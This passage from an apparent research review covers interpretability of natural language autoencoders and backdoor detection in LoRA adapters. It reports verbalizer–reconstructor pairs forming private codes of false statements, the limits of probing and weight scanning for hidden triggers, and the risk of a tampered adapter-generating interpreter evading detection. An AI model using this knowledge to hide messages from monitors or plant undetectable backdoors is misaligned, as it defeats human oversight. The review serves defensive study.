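A similar problem occurs in natural language autoencoders. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained verbalizers and reconstructors together on artificial texts whose true content was known. In all five standard runs, the pairs developed private codes, which are false statements that the reconstructor relied on. When an independent reconstructor replaced the original, the share of false statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true statements kept their effect.

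A reconstruction can also be good even when some details in the explanation are wrong. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in explanations from a published autoencoder, one at a time, and only about 2 percent of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) attributes such gaps to training, which compares each reconstruction with one activation and never requires the explanation to exclude other possibilities. An explanation must exclude them to separate a rule from its opposite. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes explanations more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. Their alternative, which models the whole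 range of activations that fit an explanation, kept the usefulness and slowed the increase in unsupported details.

Even an accurate decoder may recover information that the target model doesn't use. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text. Similarly, a decoder might recover the full request from a HyperSteer vector, including the word "not", even though the vector makes the target model do the opposite of what was requested.

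A decoder trained on directly trained adapters would be more independent, but generated adapters would differ in size and direction from the ones it learned from. It might still work on them, since the describer of Goel and colleagues learned from rank-1 adapters and worked on higher ranks. It would probably be better to train the decoder on generated adapters and label each with its measured behaviour, as Yoshida and colleagues did for fine-tuned models. An adapter that gives medical advice would then get that label whatever the request was. The developer would have to test thousands of adapters first, and the decoder would still learn only about behaviour that those tests cover.

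### Looking for hidden behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compared two ways of finding one in an adapter. Behavioural probing runs the model with many different additions to its input and looks for unusual changes in its answers. Weight scanning does not run the model, and instead computes statistics from the adapter's weights, such as how much the size of the update varies between matrices.

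The scan separated all 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Probing did equally well when the probes resembled the trigger, but otherwise missed 13 to 17 percent of the backdoors. The missed backdoors were all weak, and the scan detected every one of them.

On a related model with 7 billion parameters, the scan's AUC fell to 0.65, because random differences between training runs affected the weights more than the backdoor did. Probing still worked there with its original thresholds. On a small model from another family, the best statistic from the first model was almost useless, although others worked. Lelle therefore considers probing the more portable method, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure that the probes come close to it. There were also only four clean adapters, so the absence of false alarms is compatible with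 a true false-alarm rate as high as 53 percent.

A model trained to read weights may cope better with unfamiliar backdoors. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about the raw weights of tiny networks with harmless defects, then tested it on networks with backdoors. Across four kinds of backdoor, its AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.89, while that of the best fixed statistic ranged from 0.45 to 0.93. On the easiest kind, the model caught 94 percent of backdoors but flagged 20 percent of clean networks. If 1 percent of 10,000 adapters had backdoors, those rates would give 94 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones. The tested networks had only about 2,000 parameters, whereas a Text-to-LoRA adapter for Mistral has 3.4 million. Kabra and colleagues say feeding in whole weight matrices becomes impractical beyond a few million.

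All of this work concerns tampering with an adapter or a model. Nobody appears to have published a study of a tampered interpreter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does not include networks that generate adapters among the four places where it says an attacker can enter: the training data, the model's weights, the distribution of adapters, and the interfaces through which companies offer fine-tuning.

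A tampered interpreter could be harder to detect than a single tampered adapter, because the same fault might be in everything it produces, and a detector calibrated on its output would treat the fault as normal. An operator could load the average generated adapter by itself and run the usual safety tests, since whatever it changes probably affects most requests. The operator could also compare the hash of the interpreter's file with that of a trusted copy. Testing the average adapter would not reveal a fault confined to a few requests, and comparing hashes would not reveal a fault already in the trusted copy.
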